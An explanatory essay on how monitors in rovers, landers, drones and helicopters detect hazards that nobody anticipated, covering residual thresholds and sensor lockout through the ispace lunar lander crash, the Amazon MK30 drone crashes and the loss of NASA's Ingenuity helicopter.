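# Monitoring autonomous field systems for hazards nobody anticipated

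## How a monitor decides, and four ways it can miss a hazard

Planetary rovers, landers, drones and driverless cars are field systems, meaning robots or vehicles that act on their own outdoors or in space, where nobody controls the surroundings. People cannot repair a rover on Mars, and often cannot reach a drone or a car in time to prevent an accident, so engineers give these machines monitors. A monitor is a part of the system, or of its operators' tools, that checks measurements during operation and raises an alarm or triggers a response when they look wrong.

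"Wrong" here means different from an expectation, which is a value, range or fact that is assumed to hold when all is well. Somebody has to supply the expectations in advance, either by writing them down or by choosing the data from which software learns them. This makes it hard to detect unanticipated hazards, which are sources of harm that the designers did not name, or did not expect in that form, when they built the monitor.

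A monitor that checks for effects may catch a hazard whose cause nobody listed. *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, describes a satellite whose monitor tracks how fast the craft rotates during a turn. A stuck thruster valve, debris in a propellant line, a power failure at a valve or a spurious command can each make the rotation too slow, and one check on the rotation rate catches all of them. Engineers on NASA's Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, identified over 16,000 failure modes, which reduced to about 1,300 scenarios that could lead to loss of the mission. A monitor can catch an unlisted cause only if that cause disturbs a variable the monitor reads, by more than the monitor tolerates, while there is still time to act.

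### From measurement to response

The monitor takes a measurement, obtains a prediction of what it should be, and compares the two. If they differ by enough, the monitor raises an alarm, and the machine or a person responds. The prediction can be as crude as a constant.

*Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology* (Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, 2015) describes a generic crewed rocket in which low pressure in a propellant tank can precede an explosion. Four sensors measure the pressure, and each of three flight computers averages their readings and compares the average with a threshold. A computer recommends an abort only if the average stays beyond the threshold for a set "persistence period", so that a momentary spike doesn't end the mission.

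Monitors' responses vary widely. *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (2026) describes a spacecraft with two layers of response. On the ground, software checks limits and trends and notifies on-call operators. If a critical limit is exceeded on board, the craft first turns toward the Sun in a slow roll and then, if necessary, powers down its payload. Engineers call this kind of response "safing". NASA (2012), in a draft of its Fault Management Handbook, calls for a safing strategy to cover situations such as loss of power or loss of attitude (control over which way the craft points) whatever the cause, even when engineers cannot think of one. This is about as close as a design rule gets to covering unanticipated hazards, though it still depends on a measurement that reveals the loss.

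### Fixed limits and residuals

The simplest expectation is a fixed limit, a bound set in advance on a single measured variable. The monitor raises an alarm only when the value crosses that bound. Ball Aerospace (2018) requires two kinds of limit in COSMOS, its software for handling telemetry, the measurements that a craft sends home. Red limits traditionally mark where damage may occur. Yellow limits lie some way inside them, to give the operator a chance to respond. *A Hybrid Model-Based and Data-Driven Framework for Automated Spacecraft Fault Detection* (Pesola, Kolcio and colleagues, 2023) reports that specialists usually pick these values by hand from test data, earlier missions and judgement, and often pick them again as components degrade. Many spacecraft monitoring systems still rely on fixed limits, according to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026).

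An alarm set at the point of harm gives no advance warning. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) tested this with a patrolling robot that had to keep its uncertainty about each of ten areas below a critical level. When the robot loitered and neglected two areas, an alarm set at the critical level could go off only at or after the violation. Another monitor, which checked whether the robot was still inside a precomputed set of acceptable states, warned well before the violation. It also raised no false alerts, but three trials per configuration are weak evidence about its false-alarm rate.

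The main alternative to a fixed limit uses a prediction that changes with circumstances. A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value predicted for that moment:

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

Here y(t) is the measurement at time t and ŷ(t) is the prediction. The monitor raises an alarm when the size of the residual, |r(t)|, exceeds a threshold T.

Swinton, McGookin and Thomson (2024), in *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover*, built such a monitor in simulation. They sent the same commands to a model of a fault-free rover and to a simulated rover standing in for the real one. The monitor calculated the differences, or residuals, between the two rovers' headings and velocities. When the researchers shifted the measured heading by 10 degrees five seconds into a straight drive, the heading residual exceeded its threshold. When they instead stopped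 the front left wheel's motor, both the heading and velocity residuals exceeded their thresholds.

Even a healthy machine rarely has a residual of exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imprecise, so T has to allow for some deviation. If engineers set T close to normal behaviour, the monitor catches more real faults but also reacts to noise, which causes false alarms (alarms without a hazard). If they set it further out, there are fewer false alarms but more missed hazards (hazards without a timely alarm). No value of T eliminates both errors as long as healthy and faulty residuals overlap. *A Novel Fault Detection Approach combining Adaptive Thresholding and Fuzzy Reasoning* (2012) discusses thresholds that adapt to the model's uncertainty to keep the false alarm rate constant. This spares operators bursts of alarms when the model is poor, but someone still has to choose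 the rate.

False alarms can also do harm, so adding a monitor adds new ways for the system to fail. Johnson and colleagues point out that the machine responds to a failure that does not exist, and can lose science data, spare equipment or the whole mission as a result.

### A motor that warms by one degree a day

In an invented example, a rover's drive motor normally runs at 50 °C with a standard deviation (the typical scatter of readings) of 2 °C, and its engineers have set a fixed limit of 80 °C. The monitor takes one reading a day, always under the same load. Then a bearing begins to wear, and the growing friction raises the motor's temperature by 1 °C a day.

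The fixed limit triggers no alarm for about 30 days. A residual check predicts the temperature from the load, here 50 °C, and raises an alarm when the reading differs from that prediction by more than three standard deviations, or 6 °C. Friction causes a difference that large after about 6 days, though scatter in the readings can trigger the alarm somewhat earlier or later. If damage begins at 80 °C, the residual check leaves about 24 days to lighten the load or change the route, while the fixed limit leaves none.

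Why not tighten the threshold further? Assume that the scatter follows a bell curve and that one day's scatter is independent of the next.

| Threshold on the residual | False alarms from a healthy motor | Day by which friction has probably raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C (2 standard deviations) | one in 22 days | day 4 |
| 6 °C (3 standard deviations) | one a year | day 6 |
| 8 °C (4 standard deviations) | one in 43 years | day 8 |

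One false alarm a year is bearable for a single motor. But a spacecraft can have thousands of telemetry channels, and a thousand independent daily checks at three standard deviations would produce between two and three false alarms every day. Raising every threshold to four standard deviations cuts this to about one every 16 days and delays the warning by two days. That delay hardly matters against a margin of 24 days, but it matters a lot if the bearing would seize within a week.

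The result also depends on how the monitor estimates the load. If it uses the motor's electric current, which friction also raises, the predicted temperature rises along with the measured one, and the residual shows only part of the fault. The six-day figure assumes that the load is estimated from quantities friction does not affect, such as the slope and the commanded speed.

### When the surroundings change

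The prediction of 50 °C also assumes a particular air temperature. Suppose the engineers tested the motor in air at 20 °C, and under this load it settles 30 °C above the surrounding air. When the air reaches 30 °C in a hot season, a healthy motor runs at 60 °C. Its residual is then 10 °C, and the monitor raises an alarm almost every day.

The operators' response can make things worse. They may widen the threshold to 16 °C to stop the alarms, but once the weather is mild again, friction can grow for 16 days without triggering one. Or they may reset the expected temperature to 60 °C. If the air then cools by a degree a day for ten days while friction adds a degree a day, the motor stays at 60 °C and the residual stays around zero, even though friction has added ten degrees.

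The prediction should include air temperature: ŷ(t) = air temperature + 30 °C at this load. Weather then no longer affects the residual, and heat from friction pushes it past the 6 °C threshold after about 6 days in any season. This requires a second thermometer and someone who thinks to account for air temperature. Dust that insulates the motor housing would make the new prediction wrong, just as changes in air temperature did with the old one. The fixed limit raised no false alarm in the heat, which is a good reason to keep it alongside the prediction-based check.

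The hot season is an example of distribution shift, a change between the conditions a system was designed or trained for and those it now meets. (A distribution describes which values occur and how often.) Learned skills are as vulnerable to this shift as hand-set thresholds. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the environment or the robot's body changes.

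The shift can be sudden, as when a drone flies out of still air into a gusty canyon, or gradual, as when the seasons change. Drift is gradual change in a variable or in the surroundings, where each step looks normal. Melcher and colleagues make a similar distinction for components. "Hard" failures, such as a sensor dropping to zero, are fairly easy to detect, while "soft" ones, such as a sensor that slowly drifts, are difficult to detect without a significant number of false alarms and missed failures. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends monitoring for both sudden and gradual changes, and lists signs of shrinking margins that no single event would reveal: repeated replanning, rising uncertainty, and tasks that take longer than they used to.

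### Four ways to miss a hazard

**A value can drift and stay within its limit.** The motor does this for a month. The NASA Office of Logic Design describes a similar problem in electronics testing, where a device's leakage current was well within specification but out of line with earlier samples. Failure analysis then found a fault. The device stood out because the earlier samples all came from one wafer and had similar values. When past values vary that little, comparing new ones with them works better than an absolute limit, and methods that accumulate small deviations over time can work better still.

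**The expectation can be wrong for the present surroundings.** Pesola and colleagues warn that a poor model of normal behaviour makes normal states look faulty. A faulty state can also look normal, as with the motor in autumn, and this is more dangerous.

A measurement can also depend on such an expectation. Visual odometry estimates a system's own motion from camera images. Software picks out distinctive points, such as the edges of stones, finds them in the next image, and calculates from their displacement how the camera has moved. Adding up these small movements gives a path, but their errors accumulate too. The calculation assumes that the ground has distinctive points, that they stay still, and that the software matches each one correctly. Over bare, uniform ground the estimate can be wrong, and every check that relies on it then uses the wrong estimate. One attempt to flag such surroundings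 is the novelty detector, which scores how much an input differs from the detector's training data.

**The revealing variable may not be measured.** A monitor has a coverage gap when a hazard would not change any monitored variable enough, or early enough, to raise an alarm. Sometimes the machine's own controller creates the gap. The simulated rover used by Swinton and colleagues can compensate for increased motor friction by changing the voltage it commands, so its speed may look normal while the motor works harder. Swinton and colleagues therefore also monitor how fast the commanded voltage changes. This suits the abrupt faults in their tests, but friction that grew over weeks would change the voltage so slowly that the check might well miss it.

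Operators may also have a sensor but not check it. Pesola and colleagues note that they may inspect only some channels when they are short of labour.

Johnson and colleagues measure coverage by adding up the probabilities of all listed failure modes that could defeat a given goal, then calculating what share of that total the available checks could detect, at least in theory. This measure is useful for comparing designs but is of little help with unanticipated hazards, because a failure mode that nobody listed is missing from both the share and the total. A system could therefore have 100 per cent coverage and still be unable to detect such a failure.

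**Even when the monitor detects the hazard, the response can be too late or wrong.** Detection, diagnosis, decision and action must all happen within what NASA calls the time to criticality, which is how long a failure's effects take to cause irrevocable harm. The worn bearing allows weeks, whereas a drone that loses lift near the ground may allow a second or less. Each step can also fail. If five successive steps each work nine times in ten, the whole sequence works only 59 per cent of the time.

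*RESCUE* (2026) evaluates alarms together with the intervention they trigger. Whether a robot can still recover depends partly on its available recovery moves and the time left, so an alarm that is useful with one recovery controller may be useless with another. The experiments ran in simulation with a single scripted recovery, and all 262 failures were timeouts, so they don't measure how quickly physical damage removes recovery options.

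Even a prompt response can do harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load. For example, a monitor that correctly detects a fault in a walking robot will make it fall by cutting the power to its legs.

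## Two altitude failures: a true reading rejected and a false reading accepted

In April 2023 a lunar lander crashed because its software discarded correct altitude readings. A safety check compared each reading with a prediction and threw out any that differed too much. In December 2024 two delivery drones crashed after their software accepted false altitude readings. A similar check might have prevented those crashes.

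### A lander that slowed down 5 km too high

The Japanese company ispace built the lander for its Hakuto-R Mission 1. The lander's cargo included a 10 kg rover from the United Arab Emirates, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error*.

The lander estimated its altitude in two ways. An inertial measurement unit sensed acceleration and rotation, from which software can calculate how far a craft has moved since its last known position. A laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground. SpaceNews, which covered ispace's briefing on the crash, reports that the two altitudes had converged earlier in the descent.

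The inertial unit and the rangefinder agreed only as long as the ground was fairly level. An inertial unit measures only the craft's own motion, while a rangefinder measures the distance from the craft to whatever is below it. When a craft flies over the edge of a cliff, the rangefinder's reading jumps even though the craft has not climbed.

ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) reconstructs what happened from the flight data. The lander began its descent from about 100 km at 00:40 Japanese time on 26 April. On its way to the landing site it crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and the measured altitude rose sharply. The software compared the new readings with its own estimate and found a larger gap than its designers had expected. It classified the rangefinder as faulty and stopped using its data.

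The rangefinder was working properly. By the scheduled landing time, about 1:43, the lander was upright and had slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was actually about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly under power until it ran out of fuel and fell. SpaceNews gives the impact speed as more than 100 m/s. SpacePolicyOnline notes that amateur radio enthusiasts who had tracked the lander's signal had already concluded that it ran out of fuel.

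By then the lander had little chance of landing safely. At 1 m/s, descending 5 km takes 83 minutes. Throughout that time the engines have to cancel the Moon's gravity, which would otherwise add about 1.6 m/s to the lander's speed every second. Over 83 minutes this adds up to about 8,000 m/s, roughly five times the speed of a craft in low lunar orbit, and a lunar lander carries far too little fuel for that. The impact speed also indicates roughly where the fuel ran out. A craft has to fall about 3 km on the Moon to reach 100 m/s, so the lander can have covered at most about 2 km of the remaining 5 km under power.

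The cliff accounts for about 3 km of the 5 km error. ispace does not explain the rest. Once the software ignored the rangefinder, nothing corrected errors in the inertial estimate, and those errors may account for some of the remainder.

### Why the filter existed

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the filter was a deliberate choice "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". This worry was reasonable because a lander adjusts its braking to its altitude, and a failed rangefinder that reports a badly wrong distance can make it brake much too early or too late.

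The filter also correctly detected a mismatch. A large residual shows that the measurement and the prediction disagree, but not which of them is wrong, and ispace's software always treated the sensor as faulty.

That rule suited the original landing site better. According to SpaceNews, the mission was to land in Lacus Somniorum, a basalt plain with few craters, where a sudden jump of 3 km would almost certainly mean a broken rangefinder. ispace moved the landing to Atlas Crater after the critical design review, which settles the detailed design and which the mission had completed in February 2021. Ujiie said the move was "to maximize the benefit of the mission" for the company and its customers. The filter stayed, although a sudden jump in altitude was no longer a reliable sign of a broken rangefinder. The drive motor in the previous section's invented example had the same problem when the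 weather changed, but here people changed the surroundings by choosing a new destination.

ispace had run numerous landing simulations. It concluded afterwards that they "did not adequately incorporate the lunar environment on the navigation route". The last three words matter, because the cliff was on the way to the landing site. A team that modelled only the ground where the lander was to touch down would have missed it.

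Existing data was enough to find this cliff. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has circled the Moon since 2009 and has mapped its elevations in detail. The cliff and the filter were both known, and the hazard was unanticipated only because nobody had considered them together.

The American company Draper developed the landing software, but ispace accepted the blame and traced the failure to the requirements it had given Draper. This may help to explain why testing did not reveal the problem. If the people who write the requirements and those who set up the simulations both assume gentle terrain, the tests will not show how the software handles steep terrain.

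### How software decides to discard a reading

ispace has not given the formula for its filter. A common way to build one is innovation gating, which engineers use inside a state estimator. A state estimator is software that combines predictions with measurements to keep a running estimate of quantities such as altitude and speed. The best-known kind is the Kalman filter.

In each cycle the estimator predicts the next reading, ŷ. It also calculates a variance S, the square of the standard deviation, which describes how far a healthy reading is likely to be from that prediction. S has two parts:

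S = P + R

P is the variance of the prediction itself, and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. When the reading y arrives, the estimator calculates the residual r = y − ŷ. In this setting engineers call the residual the "innovation", because it is the part of the reading that the prediction did not already contain. The estimator rejects the reading if

r² / S > c

where c is a constant, for instance 9. Since 9 is 3 squared, this gate rejects any reading more than three standard deviations from the prediction. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the estimator loses about one healthy reading in 370, which hardly matters.

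This is the residual threshold from the previous section, but when the residual exceeds it, the estimator drops the reading and continues with its prediction instead of raising an alarm.

Take an invented lander whose predicted altitude has a standard deviation of 80 m and whose rangefinder has one of 60 m. The two combine to √(80² + 60²) = 100 m, so S is 10,000 m² and the gate accepts residuals of up to 300 m. Now the lander crosses a rim and the reading jumps by 3,000 m:

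3,000² / 100² = 900

This is a hundred times the limit of 9, so the estimator rejects the reading.

Losing one reading does no harm, but the estimator builds its next prediction on the last one, which still places the ground at its old level. The next residual is therefore also about 3,000 m, and the estimator rejects that reading too. It keeps rejecting the only data that could correct its estimate, a failure engineers call sensor lockout.

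A well-designed estimator can eventually accept the sensor again, because P should grow while no measurements come in, and this widens the gate. But the gate may widen far too slowly. For a residual of 3,000 m to pass, the combined standard deviation has to reach 1,000 m, so S must rise from 10,000 to 1,000,000 m². If P grows by 400 m² per second, this takes about 41 minutes. It takes longer if the engineers were too optimistic about their inertial unit and P grows more slowly, so an estimator that understates its own uncertainty is the most likely to lock out a healthy sensor.

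### How to reopen the gate

One remedy is to keep the rejected readings and check whether they agree with one another. Suppose the invented lander descends at 10 m/s and takes one reading per second. The table compares readings from a healthy rangefinder just after the lander crosses the rim with erratic readings from a broken one. For simplicity, S stays at 10,000 m².

| Second | Predicted altitude | Healthy rangefinder | r²/S | Broken rangefinder | r²/S |
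|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 m | 5,030 m | 918 | 5,030 m | 918 |
| 2 | 1,990 m | 4,940 m | 870 | 310 m | 282 |
| 3 | 1,980 m | 5,010 m | 918 | 7,700 m | 3,272 |
| 4 | 1,970 m | 4,960 m | 894 | 1,450 m | 27 |
| 5 | 1,960 m | 4,900 m | 864 | 9,200 m | 5,242 |

The gate rejects all ten readings. Nobody could tell the two instruments apart in the first second, but the difference is obvious by the fifth. A healthy reading should fall by about 10 m each second, give or take the sensor's noise. The difference between two noisy readings has a standard deviation of 60 × √2, or about 85 m, so a tolerance of three standard deviations is about 255 m. Every change in the healthy column is well within that tolerance, while the broken rangefinder's readings jump by thousands of metres. The estimator therefore starts using a sensor again after five rejected readings in a row if each change between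 them matches the expected fall within this tolerance.

It also has to assign more uncertainty to its own prediction. A Kalman filter corrects its estimate by a fraction P/S of the residual, here 6,400/10,000, or 64 per cent. If the software accepts one reading and changes nothing else, the estimate moves up by 1,920 m and remains 1,080 m too low. The update also reduces P, the variance of the estimate, to about 2,300 m². The next reading then scores almost 200 against the limit of 9, and the estimator starts rejecting the sensor again. If the software instead raises the standard deviation of its prediction to 3,000 m when it reopens the gate, the next reading brings the estimate to within about a metre of the rangefinder's value.

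A sensor can give five consistent readings and still be wrong. A rangefinder stuck at 5,030 m would also pass, since its readings change by 0 m instead of 10 m, well within the tolerance. The software could catch this by comparing readings taken further apart in time, because after 30 seconds the lander should be 300 m lower. But a rangefinder that always reads 3,000 m too high would pass however long the software waited.

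Another remedy is to give the estimator a map of the terrain, much as adding the air temperature corrected the prediction for the drive motor. The predicted distance to the ground then jumps at the rim along with the measured distance, and the residual stays small. However, this requires an accurate estimate of the lander's position. If the estimate is 500 m off, the predicted jump comes too early or too late, and the gate rejects healthy readings until both the lander and its estimated position have passed the rim. So even with a map, the estimator should be able to reopen the gate. The counting rule also works for cliffs that are missing from the map.

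### Two drones that shut down in the air

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has six propellers, takes off and lands vertically, and weighs about 78 pounds (35 kg) without a package, according to a noise report on the website of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. The drone measures its height above the ground with lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections.

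*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article reprinted by the insurance publication Claims Journal, gives the most detailed account of the crashes. It reports that the first drone dropped its package at a dummy house on Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December 2024, then flew back to an asphalt pad to land. At 217 feet (66 m), its software cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone's software did the same at 183 feet (56 m).

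Without air resistance, a fall from 66 m takes 3.7 seconds and ends at about 130 km/h. That leaves very little time for any other monitor to detect the mistake and restart six motors.

The accounts agree that the software was at fault but differ about the weather. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, has a record for Pendleton on that date, numbered WPR25LA063. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the record on a third-party website, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication that came from a recent software update and led to a loss of engine power. It doesn't mention rain or lidar.

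Bloomberg, which had reviewed NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying through light rain. It said the update had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain, and that these readings made the software treat the drones as landed. DroneDJ (2025) adds that the update had made the lidar more sensitive, but it relays Bloomberg's report and so is not a separate confirmation. The added detail is physically plausible, because a more sensitive detector picks up fainter reflections, including those from raindrops close to the drone.

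However, FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. A light shower could have passed over the range without reaching the nearest weather station, but that is a guess. The wrong altitude and the software update are well established, but the rain is not. If it was dry, something else set off the false readings, and a rule against flying in rain would not have prevented the crashes.

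Rain may not be the only cause. Amazon stopped its commercial drone deliveries on 17 January 2025 because, it said, dust at its Phoenix-area operation could in "extremely rare cases" lead to inaccurate altitude data. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the Pendleton crashes were not the main reason. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April.

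### The switches that Amazon removed

The earlier model, the MK27, had lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under its body that the ground pushes in when the drone touches down. Such switches are common in aircraft landing gear. One of Bloomberg's sources, who asked for anonymity, said that the MK27's software confirmed a landing if two of its three sensors agreed. On such a drone, a false lidar reading at 66 m, with neither switch pressed, would not have confirmed a landing, and the propellers would have kept turning.

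The MK30 has no squat switches. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that such a backup sensor might have prevented the crashes. Bloomberg could not establish why Amazon had removed the switches. Engineers often drop parts that seem redundant to save cost and weight. One source pointed to a change in how the drones deliver. Amazon had designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet (4 m).

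Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models and met the FAA's requirements. She said the company used several sensor inputs to rule out accidents from a wrong lidar reading, but declined to describe how they worked.

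Amazon is right that a switch can fail too. Mud or ice could jam both prongs in the pushed-in position, and they would outvote a correct lidar. But Amazon's reply doesn't make clear whether the substitute for the switches was already in use in December. If it was, it failed to prevent two crashes in four minutes. If Amazon added it afterwards, it may well be a good fix, but the drones that crashed had neither the switches nor the substitute.

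### Why no threshold would have prevented both accidents

Nothing public shows whether the MK30 used an innovation gate, but it is easy to calculate what one would have done. Suppose a drone's estimator predicts a height of 66 m with a combined standard deviation of 2.2 m, and the lidar suddenly reads zero:

66² / 2.2² = 900

The invented lander also scored 900 when it crossed the rim. With c set to 9, the estimator rejects both readings, which saves the drone but loses the lander. With c set to 1,000, it accepts both, and the drone is lost instead. I chose the drone's standard deviation to make the two scores match, and real scores would differ, but the size of a residual never shows whether the sensor or the prediction is wrong.

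The counting rule that rescues the lander would crash the drone if rain or dust kept producing readings of zero. Because those readings agree perfectly, the drone's estimator would reopen its gate after half a second, at ten readings per second, and accept that the drone was on the ground.

Engineers can do somewhat better by considering the consequences of each mistake. If the software wrongly classifies a landed drone as flying, the propellers turn for a few extra seconds, which is usually a small risk to anyone nearby. If it wrongly classifies a flying drone as landed, it cuts the power and the drone falls. The software should therefore require much stronger evidence to cut the power than to keep the propellers turning. For example, it could reduce the thrust slightly and use the accelerometer to check whether the drone starts to sink, which would mean it is still flying.

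The lander had no such safe default. It crashed after rejecting a true altitude reading, but accepting a false one could also have made it crash.

### Independent measurements and shared causes

Neither machine's software used an independent measurement in time, meaning a second measurement of the same quantity that does not fail for the same reason as the first. For the lander, this could have come from a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground with radio waves. If the laser and radar both read 5,000 m while the prediction is 2,000 m, it is far more likely that the prediction is wrong than that two different instruments have failed at the same moment and by the same amount.

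A barometer would be enough to check the drone's lidar. Air pressure is about 8 hectopascals lower at 66 m than on the ground, and raindrops in front of the lidar do not affect the barometer. Weather also changes the air pressure, and a change of one hectopascal shifts the altitude reading by 8 to 9 m. But the MK30's longest outward trip takes about seven minutes, so a barometer reset at take-off should usually stay accurate to within several metres. That is too coarse for a gentle landing but easily accurate enough to distinguish 66 m from ground level.

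The benefit of a second sensor depends on what it shares with the first. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false reading on one flight in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on one flight in a million. Now suppose that one failure in ten is what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which something such as rain, a power fault or a software update affects both sensors. Both then fail on about one flight in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

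Extra sensors add little protection if the same fault can affect all of them. The FAA noise report describes the MK30 as having a camera and avionics system with "redundancy for critical systems", but redundancy means only that there is more than one of something. Three identical lidars running the same faulty update could all wrongly detect the ground at once, and a majority vote would accept the false reading. A squat switch is useful because the rain that can mislead a lidar does not press the switch. The same concern applies to cars that rely on cameras alone, since fog can blind all the cameras at once.

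A second sensor also has to measure something that helps. A squat switch would have kept the drones' propellers turning, because the software only had to determine whether the drone had touched the ground. On the lander, a contact switch could have shown that the craft had not landed, but not that it was still 5 km up. Combined with a clock, though, the switch could have been useful. A craft that descends at 1 m/s from an estimated altitude of zero should touch down within seconds, or within a few minutes if the estimate is 100 or 200 m off. If it doesn't, the estimate is wrong, and the software has good reason to start using the rangefinder again. The lander might still not have had enough fuel left to land. Engineers choosing sensors therefore have to ask which failures each combination can distinguish.

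A shared cause can also make several machines in a fleet fail. The two drones at Pendleton had separate lidars, and they failed four minutes apart. In October 2025 two MK30s flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, the second while the crane's operator was still looking into the first impact. According to FLYING, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents American pilots, argued that this pointed to a systemic problem.

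In such cases the first crash is evidence that does not depend on the second drone's sensors. An operator's monitor could treat any unexplained loss of power as a warning about every drone with the same software, and command those in the air to hold their height or to land only once a second sensor confirms the altitude. This would sometimes interrupt a fleet because of a single broken part. At Pendleton, a false alarm would have caused very little disruption, because the drones were on a test range and had no customers waiting.

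## The Mars helicopter Ingenuity over featureless sand

On 18 January 2024 NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity landed while moving sideways too fast, and its rotor blades broke. It measured its speed with a camera, which still worked, but the sand below was so smooth that the images contained too few features to track. The lunar lander and the delivery drones crashed because their software misjudged a reading, whereas Ingenuity's software was running out of usable readings.

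NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built the 1.8 kg helicopter Ingenuity to test whether flight on Mars was possible. JPL planned up to five flights in 30 days, but Ingenuity made 72 in almost three years.

### How Ingenuity measured its speed

Signal delays of at least five minutes ruled out steering from Earth, as *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (2025) explains. JPL therefore uploaded a flight plan, and the helicopter flew it alone. Like the lunar lander, it had an inertial unit, whose errors add up over time. Measurements from a laser altimeter and a downward-facing camera corrected those errors. An extended Kalman filter, a version of the estimator described in the previous section, combined the data from all these sensors. According to *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity*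 (2024), the filter estimated position, velocity, tilt and the inertial sensors' biases.

The camera took 30 images a second, IEEE Spectrum reports, so that the software could track features on the ground by visual odometry. A single camera measures only angles, so a stone that shifts slightly could be close to a slow helicopter or far below a fast one. The altimeter settles which it is:

v = h × ω

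Here v is the speed over the ground, h is the height, and ω is how fast the features below appear to move, in radians per second. At a height of 12 m, an apparent motion of 0.1 radians per second corresponds to a ground speed of 1.2 m/s.

The formula works only if the camera can track features that all lie at the same depth h below it. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) confirms that the designers planned for "well-textured (pebbly) but flat terrain", which fairly describes the ground under the first five flights. JPL later updated the software to cope better with uneven ground, but it still needed features to track, which the sand lacked.

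### Flights 70 to 72

Ingenuity spent its last four flights over a sandy area with few rocks, according to Space.com's *'It's sort of been invincible until this moment'* (2024). On Flight 70 (22 December 2023), it photographed the widest stretch of nearly featureless ground it had ever crossed, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Travis Brown, the helicopter's chief engineer, said the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on that flight, though still within what the team had seen before.

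NASA's *Flight 71 Preview* describes a flight planned for 6 January that would cover 358 m westward at a height of 12 m in about 125 seconds. Instead, the navigation trouble triggered an emergency landing. SpaceNews reports that Ingenuity touched down with a horizontal speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times what its designers had allowed for. It bounced and ploughed through the sand but did not appear to be damaged.

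Flight 72 was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and determine its location. Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered, took pictures, and began to descend 19 seconds into the flight. At around 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

All four blades had snapped about a third of the way from the tip, which suggests that similar loads had bent them all. The team first suspected that the blades had hit the ground, but dropped that idea because of this pattern. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, told CBS News that the helicopter had also come down on probably the steepest slope of any of its flights. It hit the slope while moving sideways, and its body whipped round to line up with the ground. The stiff rotor had to tilt with the body almost instantly, which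 bent the fast-moving blades beyond their limits. The damaged rotor then shook so violently that it tore off the rest of one blade, and the resulting surge in power demand cut communications.

The investigators call this the most likely of several possible scenarios. The flight data directly supports the claim that the navigation system lost features to track. The high sideways speed on Flight 72 is inferred from photographs of the disturbed sand, but the inference is strong because the same thing had happened 12 days earlier. The investigators are least sure of the order of events around touchdown. Grip said fatigue, or unnoticed damage from Flight 71, could have made the blades break just before landing instead of just after. He also said steep slopes had only "possibly" combined with the bland terrain to degrade the navigation.

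### Why the estimated speed can look normal

A monitor that compares the helicopter's speed with the flight plan can easily miss this kind of failure, because its only measure of speed is the same estimate the flight controller steers by. Suppose the plan calls for zero sideways speed, and the helicopter is drifting at 1 m/s while the estimator puts its speed at zero. The controller makes no correction, and the monitor calculates a residual of zero. If the estimate then wanders to 0.3 m/s, the controller tilts the helicopter until the estimate returns to zero, so it constantly removes the discrepancy that the monitor is supposed to find.

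A small error in the estimated tilt has the same effect. If the estimator treats the craft as level when it actually leans by one degree, its thrust pushes it sideways. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 m/s², so the sideways acceleration is

3.7 × sin 1° ≈ 0.065 m/s²

About 12 seconds passed on Flight 72 between the loss of features and the landing. Without useful corrections from the camera, a tilt error of one degree would add 0.8 m/s in that time, which is already above the design value. An error of three degrees would add 2.3 m/s. These figures are illustrations, since JPL's announcement doesn't give the actual tilt error.

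The alternative is to monitor the quality of the evidence behind the estimate, most simply by counting the tracked features. If each feature gives the speed with a random error of 0.5 m/s, averaging 100 of them reduces the error to 0.05 m/s, but averaging four reduces it only to 0.25 m/s. A falling count is therefore a warning even when the estimated speed looks normal.

The position of the features also affects the speed estimate. If a helicopter is 12 m above a 20-degree slope, a ripple 6 m away on the uphill side is only about 9.8 m below the camera's level. The ripple therefore appears to move faster than it would on flat ground, and v = h × ω gives 1.22 m/s when the true speed is 1 m/s. A ripple 6 m away on the downhill side gives 0.85 m/s. With features on both sides, the errors mostly cancel, and the average is about 1.03 m/s. But if all the visible features, however many there are,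 lie along one crest on the uphill side, the estimate is 22 per cent too high.

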